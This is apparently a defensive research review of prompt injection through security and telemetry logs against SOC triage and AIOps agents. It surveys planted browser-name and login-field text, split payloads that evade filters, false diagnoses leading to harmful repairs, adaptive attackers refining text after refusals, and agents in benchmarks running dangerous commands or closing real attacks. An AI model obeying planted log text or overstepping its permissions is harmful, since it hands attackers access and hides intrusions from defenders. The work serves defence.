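Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags and a warning, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the risk because a quarter of the attempts were disguised orders, which never worked, and a real attacker would prefer text that works. If the attacker always used the most successful kind of text for each task, the average would be about 68% with no defence, 43% with tags and a warning, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed answers. On that measure, the filter is at least as good as fixed answers, but more than a quarter of attacks succeed against either.

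Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested defences in layers in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, whereas Pandey and Bhujang did not combine the filter with fixed answers. They gave three models in commercial use a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The planted text aimed to hide an attack, raise a false alarm, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, it succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and up to 88.2%. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

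That remainder matters because an outsider loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. If every attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, eight attempts would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a SOC may notice the failures, so the calculation only illustrates why a low success rate per attempt does not make a system safe.

Karanjai and colleagues also found a way around filters that inspect one entry at a time. They split the planted text across several entries, each harmless by itself, which the model then read together. This worked 76.4% of the time. Pandey and Bhujang's model judged entries one at a time, so their results don't cover this weakness. The Karanjai study reported much higher success rates, but the two teams used different texts and counted different outcomes as success, so the rates don't show that its three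 models were more vulnerable than gpt-4o-mini.

### Whether the text reaches the model

Planted text has no effect if the model never reads it. Many log assistants first search a database for the entries that best match the analyst's question and pass only those to the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured how much this step matters, using five small open models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The planted text was in the browser-name field of a web request. An attack counted as successful if the model's summary repeated the attacker's instruction, for example by telling staff to report the incident to the attacker's email address.

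Over 2,250 runs, 16.1% of attacks succeeded, but the rate depended heavily on how many entries the system had to search:

| Entries available | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | One entry disguised as a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never reached the model) |
| 100 | 0% (never reached the model) | 1.2% | 0% |

Two of the zeros therefore don't show whether the models could resist the text. In the other two, the text reached the model every time and still failed, perhaps because there were so many genuine entries around it. In the small batch, repeating the text made the attack less effective, possibly because the models came to treat the repeated text as noise.

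A large volume of logs is still a poor defence. In the Lisbon case, an investigator would ask about one account over a few hours, which would produce only a small batch of logs. Planted text that mentions failed logins would also look relevant to that question. Average susceptibility across the five models ranged from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but Emerging Evaluations Project warns against choosing a model on that basis. A model may ignore planted instructions because it follows instructions poorly in general.

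### Evidence from real logging systems

Synthetic log entries are tidier than real ones. Real logging systems shorten and reformat entries, which could stop planted text from working or, as Pandey and Bhujang acknowledge, help it work.

Some real log fields have plenty of room for planted text. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, first published in September 2025, describes a demonstration in which a consultant at the security company LevelBlue planted text in the browser name of a web request and in the user name of a failed remote login. When a chatbot summarised each log, it replaced the attacker's network address with a false one and did not mention the change.

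The consultant later disclosed that a third example involved Windows. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, the documentation the consultant found limited user names to 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 characters in the user name of a failed login and another 120 in the domain field beside it. The consultant used this space for text that made a payroll computer appear in the summary as the source of the failed logins. An analyst who believed the summary might investigate payroll while the real attack continued elsewhere.

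Microsoft replied that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. This was a judgement about Windows, since the consultant had reported the length of the two fields. LevelBlue did not name the model that wrote the summary, and the demonstration did not involve Microsoft's own Security Copilot. A 20-character limit would have made this attack much harder, but attackers could still have planted text in web addresses and browser names. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because the chatbot read a single entry and its instructions contained no warning about untrusted text. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often, since LevelBlue gives no count of failed attempts.

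Slides from a talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia 2026 mention a similar result by the security firm Sygnia, which altered a model's summaries for SOC analysts by adding comments to a script for PowerShell, a Windows command language. Comments have no effect when the script runs, but they are still in the log entry that the model summarises.

At DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, Seymour of Salesforce presented the closest work to a test of a whole working system. Seymour listed the attacker-controlled fields that survive entry into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each one reached the agents that read the SIEM and changed their behaviour. This fills the main gap left by synthetic logs. The conference abstract presents the threat as real but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

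### Tests on a current model

Most of these experiments used models that are now out of date, and the failure of override orders against gpt-4o-mini shows how quickly an attack can stop working. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in November 2026. The logs came from a simulation of a large technology company, based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. For each alert, the model read up to 25 events and some background, such as a person's role and usual working hours. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data.

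The models made serious mistakes before any attacker interfered. Both removed about 90% of the false alarms, but of 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, Gemini 4 closed every alert on 12 and flash-lite on 17. Anyone who tests planted text has to separate its effect from these errors.

Canale did so by running the same cases with and without the text. Fixed orders, placed in every field the attacker could write, caused flash-lite to close one case but backfired in three others, which it kept open although it had closed them without the orders. Gemini 4 closed no case because of the orders and sometimes judged the altered cases malicious. Pandey and Bhujang's finding about override orders therefore holds for a much newer model.

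An attacker who adapted the text did better. Canale had another model write a text, showed it only the verdict, and had it try again. Flash-lite had already closed 19 of the 46 cases without any planted text. Of the remaining 27, it closed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text. It closed 17% of the other 24 after the first attempt, and no more after three further attempts.

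The texts that worked were plausible stories, not orders. Examples include a file name suggesting an approved debugging session, a command that resembled a routine health check, and a reason for emergency access with a ticket number attached. These stories resemble the false claims of authority that worked on gpt-4o-mini. The texts also transferred between models to some extent. When Canale reused texts written against the two Gemini models on a small model trained for triage, the share of cases that model wrongly closed rose from 28% without the texts to between 36% and 40% with them.

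The 17% for Gemini 4 is only four cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. Chance may also explain some of the four, because about one verdict in ten changed between Canale's paired runs for reasons other than the planted orders. The attacker was a small model on a limited budget, and a skilled person might do better. In other respects the test favoured the attacker. The attacker was given the verdicts, which an outsider seldom learns from a real SOC, although the first-attempt figures do not depend on that. Some of the altered fields, such as a program's command line, can be changed only by someone already inside the network.

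Another DEF CON 34 presentation, *The Weight of Evidence* by Microsoft's Wilson, found the same weakness by changing only one piece of evidence in each trial of a triage agent. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning remained coherent, so an analyst who reviewed only the explanation would see nothing wrong. Canale likewise found that the models misjudged real entries but never cited an event absent from the evidence. Wilson concludes that SOCs should monitor silent closures before noisy escalations.

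### Defending against a plausible story

Warning a model that log fields are data and not instructions does little against a false story planted in a log, because the story is data. The model can correctly treat the story as evidence, and its only mistake is believing it.

Filters can also miss a false maintenance note, because it need not contain any phrase they search for. In Gazani and colleagues' defence, the SIEM searches incoming entries for known injection phrases, excessive length and suspicious encodings. It moves what it finds into a separate field and strips out the instruction. The model then checks the cleaned alert for signs of manipulation, and later checks its own answer. The researchers report that the layers work well together against a range of injections, but if a false note passes the filter, the check that follows depends on a model that reads the same note.

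The design also usefully reports blocked attempts to analysts. Ordinary visitors have no reason to write to a security model through a login form, so planted text is itself a sign of an attack. In Canale's test, more than 80% of the adaptive attacker's attempts led the models to classify the case as malicious.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields behind any verdict that activity is harmless. Software could then reject a verdict that is based only on fields an outsider can write. If the evidence is a ticket number, the software could also look for the ticket in the company's own records. Neither check requires the model to detect a lie, but Pandey and Bhujang did not test them.

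Canale tested limits on when the model could close alerts. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The adaptive attacker then targeted seven of the remaining attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but both had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence, so analysts would still have seen them.

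## Whether planted text can make an agent take a harmful action

An assistant misled by planted text can only give bad advice, but an agent may act on it. The harm then depends on the agent's permissions. If it can install software, edit firewall rules or lock accounts, it may give the attacker access or lock out staff.

To get into more accounts, the intruder in the Lisbon example might plant text in failed logins, claiming that the codes sent to employees' phones as the second login step have stopped working and recommending that this step be switched off until engineers can repair it. If the agent believes this and has permission to change login settings, every employee loses a layer of protection. Another attacker might make an administrator's account look stolen, so that the agent locks out the person best placed to stop the real attack.

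The main experiments concern harmful changes to servers and cloud accounts. They show how planted text can lead an agent to act, but none measured how often it makes an agent lock out a legitimate user.

### A false diagnosis with a harmful repair

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied agents for IT operations (AIOps), which keep an organisation's software running. When a website starts returning errors, for example, the agent reads telemetry (logs, performance measurements and traces of requests through the system) to look for the cause, then recommends a repair or carries one out. The researchers did not test their attack on SOC agents, but they expect it to work on them too, because these agents read similar data and follow similar steps.

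The attacker in their experiments had no password and did not know which model the agent used. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker surveys the public parts of the system, for example to learn which web server it runs, and chooses a "repair" that would weaken it.
2. A program called AIOpsDoom finds the places where the site accepts input and sends faulty requests that contain the planted text. Applications often log failed requests in detail to help engineers find faults, so some of the text ends up in the telemetry.
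3. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the planted text and adopts the repair, and the attacker exploits the weakness it creates.

Intruders normally avoid setting off alerts, but here an alert helps the attacker because it makes the agent read the logs. The attacker also doesn't need to know in advance which fields the system records. On one test application, AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests, and the planted text appeared in 29 telemetry entries.

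The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that fits it. It contains no command to ignore the agent's instructions. Because the agent's task is to find a cause and a remedy, it can serve the attacker while still doing that task. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", after reward hacking, the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy a goal as written but not as intended.

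The attack was tested on three demonstration applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), using two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. One repair installed software from a source the attacker controlled, another returned a program to an old version with known security holes, and the third weakened a setting, for example by removing encryption from internal health checks. Each of the 36 combinations was run five times, for a total of 180 trials.

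On average, the agent produced the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel service, the hardest target. Including the 13 failed runs the paper also counts on the hotel service would lower that rate to 78%. There, the attacker could plant text only in records of requested web addresses. In web addresses, codes replace spaces and many other characters, and the agent often ignored the garbled text.

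The attack worked 84% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time on GPT-4o. Canale's results with Gemini 4 also suggest that stronger models resist better, and newer models have since replaced both GPT models. But the attacker did not adapt the text to the agent's responses, and one who did could succeed more often against GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten well-known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. They tested these on the social network with GPT-4o, which had been easy to attack. None of the phrases worked. In more than half of the runs, the agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures. Orders had also worked less well than stories in tests on assistants.

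The 90% is the share of trials in which the agent's answer matched the attacker's repair, not the share that ended in a break-in. In some organisations, a person would have to approve that answer. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the answer matched the repair. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no errors.

### True details in a false report

The agents often added their own facts to the attacker's diagnosis. In one run, the planted text blamed the web server for the errors. The agent looked up the server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and included the correct version in its report as part of the explanation.

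A reviewer who checked the version number would find it accurate and might trust the rest of the report more. But the attacker's own requests, many of them for pages that did not exist, had caused the errors. The agent's only evidence for blaming the version was the attacker's sentence. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to check whether the version had caused the errors, which takes more work than confirming a number.

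Pasquini and colleagues did not show these reports to human reviewers, so the effect on approval is unknown. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the plausible reasons that accompanied wrong verdicts came from other emails. An agent that investigates the real system can instead support a false conclusion with facts about that system.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

Before the agent reads the data, the researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces the values that outsiders could have written. It does this without deciding whether a piece of text is malicious.

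To set up this defense, the defender runs the attacker's method against the system but sends a harmless marker word instead of a false diagnosis. Outsiders can write to any telemetry field that then contains the marker. A language model writes a template for each type of entry, labeling those fields as untrusted. Once the agent is running, software compares each entry with the templates and replaces untrusted values with placeholders such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused forty errors. Engineers keep access to the original entries.

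The method assumes that the system produces a limited set of entry types that the defender can list in advance, that the entries have enough structure for software to separate the fields, and that text from outsiders contributes little to finding the fault.

All three held well enough in the test applications. AIOpsShield needed between 12 and 132 templates per application, and no attack succeeded when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also gave an agent 12 fault-finding tasks, three times each, without any attacker. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

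Both results come from conditions that favoured the defence. The attack used the same program that had found the fields to protect, so it was unlikely to reach a field the defence had missed. The 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and an unregistered database user, and solving them required no text typed by outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a careful defender can find more input fields than an attacker because the defender has the source code. They acknowledge that planted text could still get through in entries without a regular structure, and that AIOpsShield does not cover other routes, such as a malicious tool that the agent uses.

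A SOC would have more trouble with the third assumption. When someone probes a website for a database weakness, the requested web address is the evidence. If a placeholder replaced it, a model could count the requests but not tell what they were. The assumption fits the impossible-traveller alert better because the times, outcomes and network addresses contain no free text from an outsider, and a stable placeholder would still show that both logins used one account. A SOC could therefore remove outsiders' text from some types of alert, but doing so for others would remove the evidence of the attack.

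### Commands copied from cloud logs

Some agents run a command simply because a log entry recommends it. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this with agents that debug cloud systems. Its benchmark contains 32 realistic logs and reports with a harmful command planted in them, and 10 harmless ones for comparison. The commands would have granted extra privileges, stolen data, changed settings, created new resources or run the attacker's code. When a model issued a command, Shah's software intercepted it before it could run and counted it as executed.

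Shah ran the benchmark on eight models in April 2026. He gave each model each text five times, for 160 attack trials per model under each set of instructions. In the main test, the instructions allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. Another version required it to report its findings and not execute any fixes.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs | Ran the planted command when told not to act |
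|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The attack counted as successful only if the model copied the planted command exactly and ran it before any other dangerous command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did this, but it ran some other dangerous command while investigating in about a fifth of the trials with planted text. It ran none on the harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands of any kind about as often on the harmless logs as on the logs with planted text, so the planted text may not have changed how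 often it ran them.

Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs. Some of those logs described repairs that staff had already completed, as a test of whether a model would repeat them. An agent that repeats such repairs can damage a system even without an attacker.

Recognising an attack did not always stop an agent from taking a harmful action. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted text as suspicious in 80% of trials but still ran the planted command in some. Gemini 2.5 Pro once detected that a command would send data to an outside address, removed the address and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

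Plausible wording again worked better than an obvious order. GPT-4o resisted a crude override in all five attempts, but it ran the planted command in all five attempts where the text cited an invented company procedure.

Telling the models not to act lowered the rate to 2% or less for seven of the eight, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials. The instruction also prevents automatic repair, which is the main reason to have such an agent. An organisation willing to do without automatic repair could take away the agent's tools instead, which would stop Llama as well.

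Shah wrote all the texts by hand and used simple, unvalidated rules to decide which commands were dangerous. The tools accepted any command, while a commercial agent's tools may be more limited. The results are most useful for comparing models with broad permissions, though newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

### Why filters missed the text

Cloud providers sell filters that inspect a model's input for prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of Shah's 32 attack texts, the one with the most obvious override command, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI also flagged one, along with a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the data that tools return to a model, so it never examined the logs.

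The filters did detect the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log formatting. Shah's explanation is that developers train such filters on direct orders to a model, while timestamps, error codes and service names make a planted command look like part of an ordinary fault report. When Shah reported the bypass, Google replied that bypasses of its AI safety filters were outside the scope of its reward programme.

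Pasquini and colleagues had similar results with false diagnoses. Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a detector from academic researchers, flagged 15%. Pasquini's team used software that checked the telemetry line by line, so the detectors' failure cannot be due to a large amount of surrounding text. The diagnoses, like a false maintenance note, contained no instruction for a filter to recognise.

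### Blocked requests that still cause harm

At DEF CON in August 2026, the start-up Tenet Security used a technique it calls GhostJacking to attack agents connected to three widely used products. The case closest to SOC work involves Cloudflare, whose services include a firewall for websites.

The attacker sends a request that the firewall will block, with planted text in the browser name. The firewall blocks the request and logs the text word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent reads the text, which looks like a security scanner's report of a problem with the company's DNS records. These records tell other computers where to find the company's website and mail server. The agent changes the records to fix the reported problem and tells the analyst that the issue is resolved. The company's web and email traffic can now go to the attacker.

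SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet's attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. In Shah's benchmark, the same model never ran a planted command.

The two results are compatible. Shah used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet wrote its text for a particular product and task. Tenet also had one AI session refine an attack on another, and each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept. A score of zero on fixed texts is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps rewriting them. Tenet's 90% is also hard to interpret because neither SecurityWeek nor SC Media reports how many attempts it is based on.

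The other two demonstrations relied on keys that companies leave on public web pages so that browsers can send error reports. Tenet used a key for Datadog, a monitoring service, to submit a false urgent error. An engineer's agent read it, ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys.

The attack using Sentry, which collects software errors, passed through two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent accepted the fix because it came from Seer and ran the attacker's code.

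The number of companies at risk is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to reflect how many of them use the products, since SecurityWeek reports that nearly half use Cloudflare and nearly half use Datadog. The Cloudflare attack also requires an agent that can read the firewall's log and change the company's settings. Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

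Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, says it reported all three attacks and that the problems were fixed before the talk where a fix was possible. It also says the platforms acknowledge that they cannot remove the underlying weakness at their end, but SC Media gives their position only in Tenet's words. HEAL Security reports that Sentry acknowledged Tenet's earlier findings in June and introduced a measure covering content across its platform. Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* reports that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. Both reports may be right, because a measure against certain content would still let outsiders submit error reports. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw in Claude Desktop that let data leave a restricted environment.

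### Attacks outside the laboratory

All the GhostJacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*. Tenet Security had tested an earlier version of the Sentry attack outside the laboratory. Its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that the company found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on planted error reports. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* adds that Tenet marked its requests as research and collected limited technical data, not secrets.

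This is stronger evidence than a demonstration on the researchers' own machines, because the agents belonged to other people. The success rate is still unknown, because many of the 2,388 organisations may have had no agent reading their error reports. The agents were also used to write software rather than to defend networks.

An attacker's attempt in February 2026 failed. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) summarises Datadog's account of two reports that the attacker filed in one of the company's public software projects. The reports told the Claude-based agent that sorts incoming issues to relabel every issue, give the attacker's account control over parts of the code and post a message to the company's chat system. Claude described the request as malicious and went on sorting issues as usual. However, this agent triaged software issues rather than security alerts,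 and the attacker used undisguised orders, which had also failed in most of the experiments.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers infected one engineer's computer through a compromised developer tool and another's through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used the second computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

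Constantin does not say that the tool had a security role or mention planted text. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have been able to use the tool as that employee. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that no other step required a model.

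The Binance case therefore shows that an intruder can use a company's own AI tool to reach more of its systems, not that text in logs can hijack a SOC agent. This makes it relevant to the narrower question of permissions. Neither account explains what access the tool had, so it is unclear whether tighter limits would have stopped the attackers.

### What each defence stops and costs

Planted text causes harm only if it reaches the agent, the agent treats it as true, and the agent can act on it before anyone intervenes. Each of the main defences blocks a different one of these steps.

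| Defence | What it can stop | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out suspicious text | Familiar orders to the model | Plausible stories and fault reports get through | Low, but so is the protection |
| Removing all outsiders' text | Any text in a field the defender has found | Text arrives through a missed field or another route | The agent loses evidence that a SOC often needs |
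| Narrow permissions | Actions for which the agent has no tool | The agent misuses the tools it has or reports a false finding | People must do the remaining work |
| Separating the reader from the actor | Planted commands and unexpected kinds of action | The reader passes on a false verdict | Responses are less flexible |
| Human approval | Actions that the reviewer recognises as wrong | The reviewer approves a convincing mistake | Delay and staff time |

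**Narrow permissions** work even when the attacker's text completely misleads the model. In the Cloudflare demonstration, the agent had one connection for reading data and another for making changes. Without the second, it could have written a false report but could not have redirected any traffic. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends giving agents that read logs and alerts no permission to make changes, and giving each agent its own identity with as few privileges as possible.

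An agent with read-only access can still leak information if it can read passwords and send data outside the organisation. Tenet's free tool for coding agents therefore blocks outgoing network connections by default and stops the agent from reading stored credentials. A SOC agent that looks up suspicious addresses in an outside database needs some outgoing access, so its operators would have to allow each of those services individually.

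For a SOC, the larger drawback of a read-only agent is delay, since it has to wait for someone to lock a stolen account. A compromise is to limit the damage a mistake can do. For example, the agent might be allowed to lock ordinary employees' accounts for one hour, but not administrators' accounts, and no more than five accounts before an analyst reviews the case. An attacker could still make it lock out up to five employees before that review.

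**Separating the reader from the actor** addresses the problem that Tenet blames for all three of its attacks: the same AI can read outside data and act on it. Using two agents is not enough. In the Sentry demonstration, Seer read the false report and another agent acted, but the attacker's fix passed between them as ordinary text.

A stricter design would let the reader pass on only a few values that software can check. For the Lisbon alert, these might be the account's identifier, taken from the server's record, and a choice between "lock" and "do not lock". A fixed playbook would then carry out the choice without reading the log. An attacker could no longer pass a command to the playbook, but could still influence the choice, as with the fixed answers in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

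Separation also suits some tasks better than others. Pasquini and colleagues point out that defences based on fixed policies or expected behaviour are hard to apply to incident response, because nobody can list all the right steps in advance. This is a serious problem for an agent that repairs unfamiliar faults, but less so for containing a stolen account, where a SOC may need only a few standard actions.

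Software can also check each command just before the agent runs it. Shah suggests allowing commands that only read data, asking a person before making changes, and blocking commands that alter privileges or open a command shell. Filters on the model's output caught some dangerous commands in *LogJack*, because such commands often have a recognisable form. But Shah did not test the full scheme, and some harmful actions look routine. For example, engineers return programs to older versions for good reasons, but this was also the most successful harmful repair in the AIOps experiments.

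**Human approval** can catch harmful actions that look routine if the reviewer examines the reason for them. Microsoft's phishing trial gives little reason to expect that reviewers will, and the true details that agents add may make approval even less reliable. Showing reviewers where the idea for a repair came from might help. If the only sentence recommending a change to the DNS records came from the browser name in a blocked request, even a non-expert could reject the change. None of these studies tested this.

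Human approval is most practical for actions that are rare and can wait. Tenet's tool asks for approval of every command. One engineer supervising one agent might tolerate that, but a SOC with thousands of alerts could not. Turning off a login check or changing DNS records is rare and can usually wait an hour for a second opinion. Locking a stolen account often can't wait, so strict limits on which accounts the agent may lock are a better safeguard.

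## Whether a risk assessment can keep up with changing threats

Before a SOC lets an agent close alerts or lock accounts, someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. A risk assessment lists the ways an attacker could influence the system, estimates how likely each is to succeed and how much harm it would do, and determines which controls the organisation needs. The likelihood estimates are based on experiments with particular models and attacks, and both the models and the attacks can change within months. Harm depends mostly on the agent's permissions, which the organisation sets.

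### The routes into one agent

Suppose an agent handles login alerts like the one from Lisbon. It searches the SIEM, looks up network addresses in an outside database of known threats, and reads company documents and notes from earlier cases. It can close an alert, and it can lock as many as five ordinary employees' accounts for an hour each before an analyst reviews the case. Its attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can influence it, includes telemetry, retrieved documents and threat reports, tool connectors, credentials, and the model's supply chain.

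Text typed into a failed login reaches the agent through telemetry. Text can also reach it through documents the agent looks up, as in the failed attempt to take over Datadog's issue-sorting agent through reports in a public software project. Gazani and colleagues pointed out that threat databases that accept reports from the public offer the same opening. Text that the agent stores today in its case notes may influence a verdict next month. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among the ways four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July.

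Another of those July attacks went through a tool connector, the software that links a model to other systems. The security firm Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had clicked, so six lines of code were enough to fake one. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently. The attacker did not need to mislead the model with a story. An assessor of the login agent should therefore ask how each connector verifies who sent a request.

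The agent also holds credentials for the SIEM and for the system that locks accounts. Anyone who copies them can use both systems without going through the model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. An attacker's software can now find and try any of the login agent's keys left in a file or a log.

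The SOC has little control over the supply chain, because a vendor trains the model on text from many sources and updates it from time to time. In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker plants chosen texts in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied such attacks with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute and reported in October 2025 that they may be easier than researchers had believed. The finding comes from research rather than a known attack on a SOC, but a SOC has few ways to check a model for backdoors itself. The software around the model is a more familiar weak point. The thieves who robbed Binance infected one engineer's computer through a compromised developer tool.

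### Estimating the harm

An assessor can estimate harm without running an experiment by assuming that an attacker has completely misled the agent and asking what the agent could then do.

| What the login agent can do | Worst result if an attacker controls the decision | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | An intruder continues until another alert or a person notices | Fixed rules that send the riskiest alerts to analysts |
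| Lock accounts | Five employees lose access for an hour each | The caps on number and time |
| Query an outside database | Company data leaves inside the query | Software that lets only a network address through |
| Write notes for later cases | Wrong verdicts on many later alerts | An administrator who approves each note |

Closing an alert is the most dangerous of these permissions because no cap limits the harm from a missed intrusion, whereas the caps on locking accounts hold however badly the agent errs. The table would be different if someone stole the agent's credentials. The thief could ignore any caps that exist only in the agent's instructions, so the system that locks the accounts has to enforce the caps.

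### Estimating the likelihood

Estimates of likelihood need data. Pandey and Bhujang measured an average attack success rate of 11.8% on a small model that could give only fixed answers. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − 0.118 = 0.882. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, the probability that 20 in a row all fail is

0.882²⁰ ≈ 0.08.

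The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is therefore about 92%. An attacker who can plant text with a failed login can easily make that many attempts. If the logging system cuts or garbles the text in half of them, the success rate per attempt falls to 5.9%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 falls to about 70%.

The assumption that attempts are independent fails in several ways. The 11.8% is an average over 12 combinations of four kinds of text and three tasks. No attempt succeeded in five of the combinations, the rate was 1% in another, and it ranged from 10% to 38% in the other six. If an attacker picks a combination at random and keeps to it for 20 attempts, the average chance of at least one success is only about 50%, because five of the 12 combinations never worked. An attacker who knows which combinations work needs far fewer attempts. A forged ending aimed at a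 summary succeeded 38% of the time, so five independent attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one success.

Repeating a failed attempt with the same text adds little. Pandey and Bhujang ran the model at a setting that makes it choose the most likely next word each time, so an identical entry will usually get an identical answer.

In Canale's tests on Gemini models, the formula overestimated how often repeated attacks succeed. Based on the adaptive attacker's first-attempt success rate against Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, it predicted success in 86% of cases within eight attempts, but the actual rate was 56%. Against Gemini 4, it predicted about 52% within four attempts, but the rate stayed at 17%. Some cases are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard case mostly fail, even when the attacker rewrites the text each time.

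A SOC can also cut the series of attempts short by blocking the attacker. Suppose that each attempt has an 11.8% chance of success and a separate 10% chance, a figure invented for illustration, of leading the SOC to block the attacker for good. The chance of a success within 20 attempts then falls from 92% to about 54%. To get the same protection from a more resistant model alone, the SOC would need one that planted text misleads less than 4% of the time. An attacker who returns from a new address can start again, but an assessment should still account for detection as well as resistance.

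An assessor who needs a forecast should let the attacker change the text and try repeatedly, then report in how many cases the attacker eventually succeeds.

### When old evidence predicts the wrong attack

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a simple program that replaces the model so that others can rerun the study without paying for one. They calibrated it on earlier findings about prompt injection. For plain override orders with no defence, the program predicted that 92% of malicious entries would be labelled harmless, but the real model labelled none of them harmless.

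The other predictions were poor too. On average, they missed the measured rate by 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for advice. The correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for advice.

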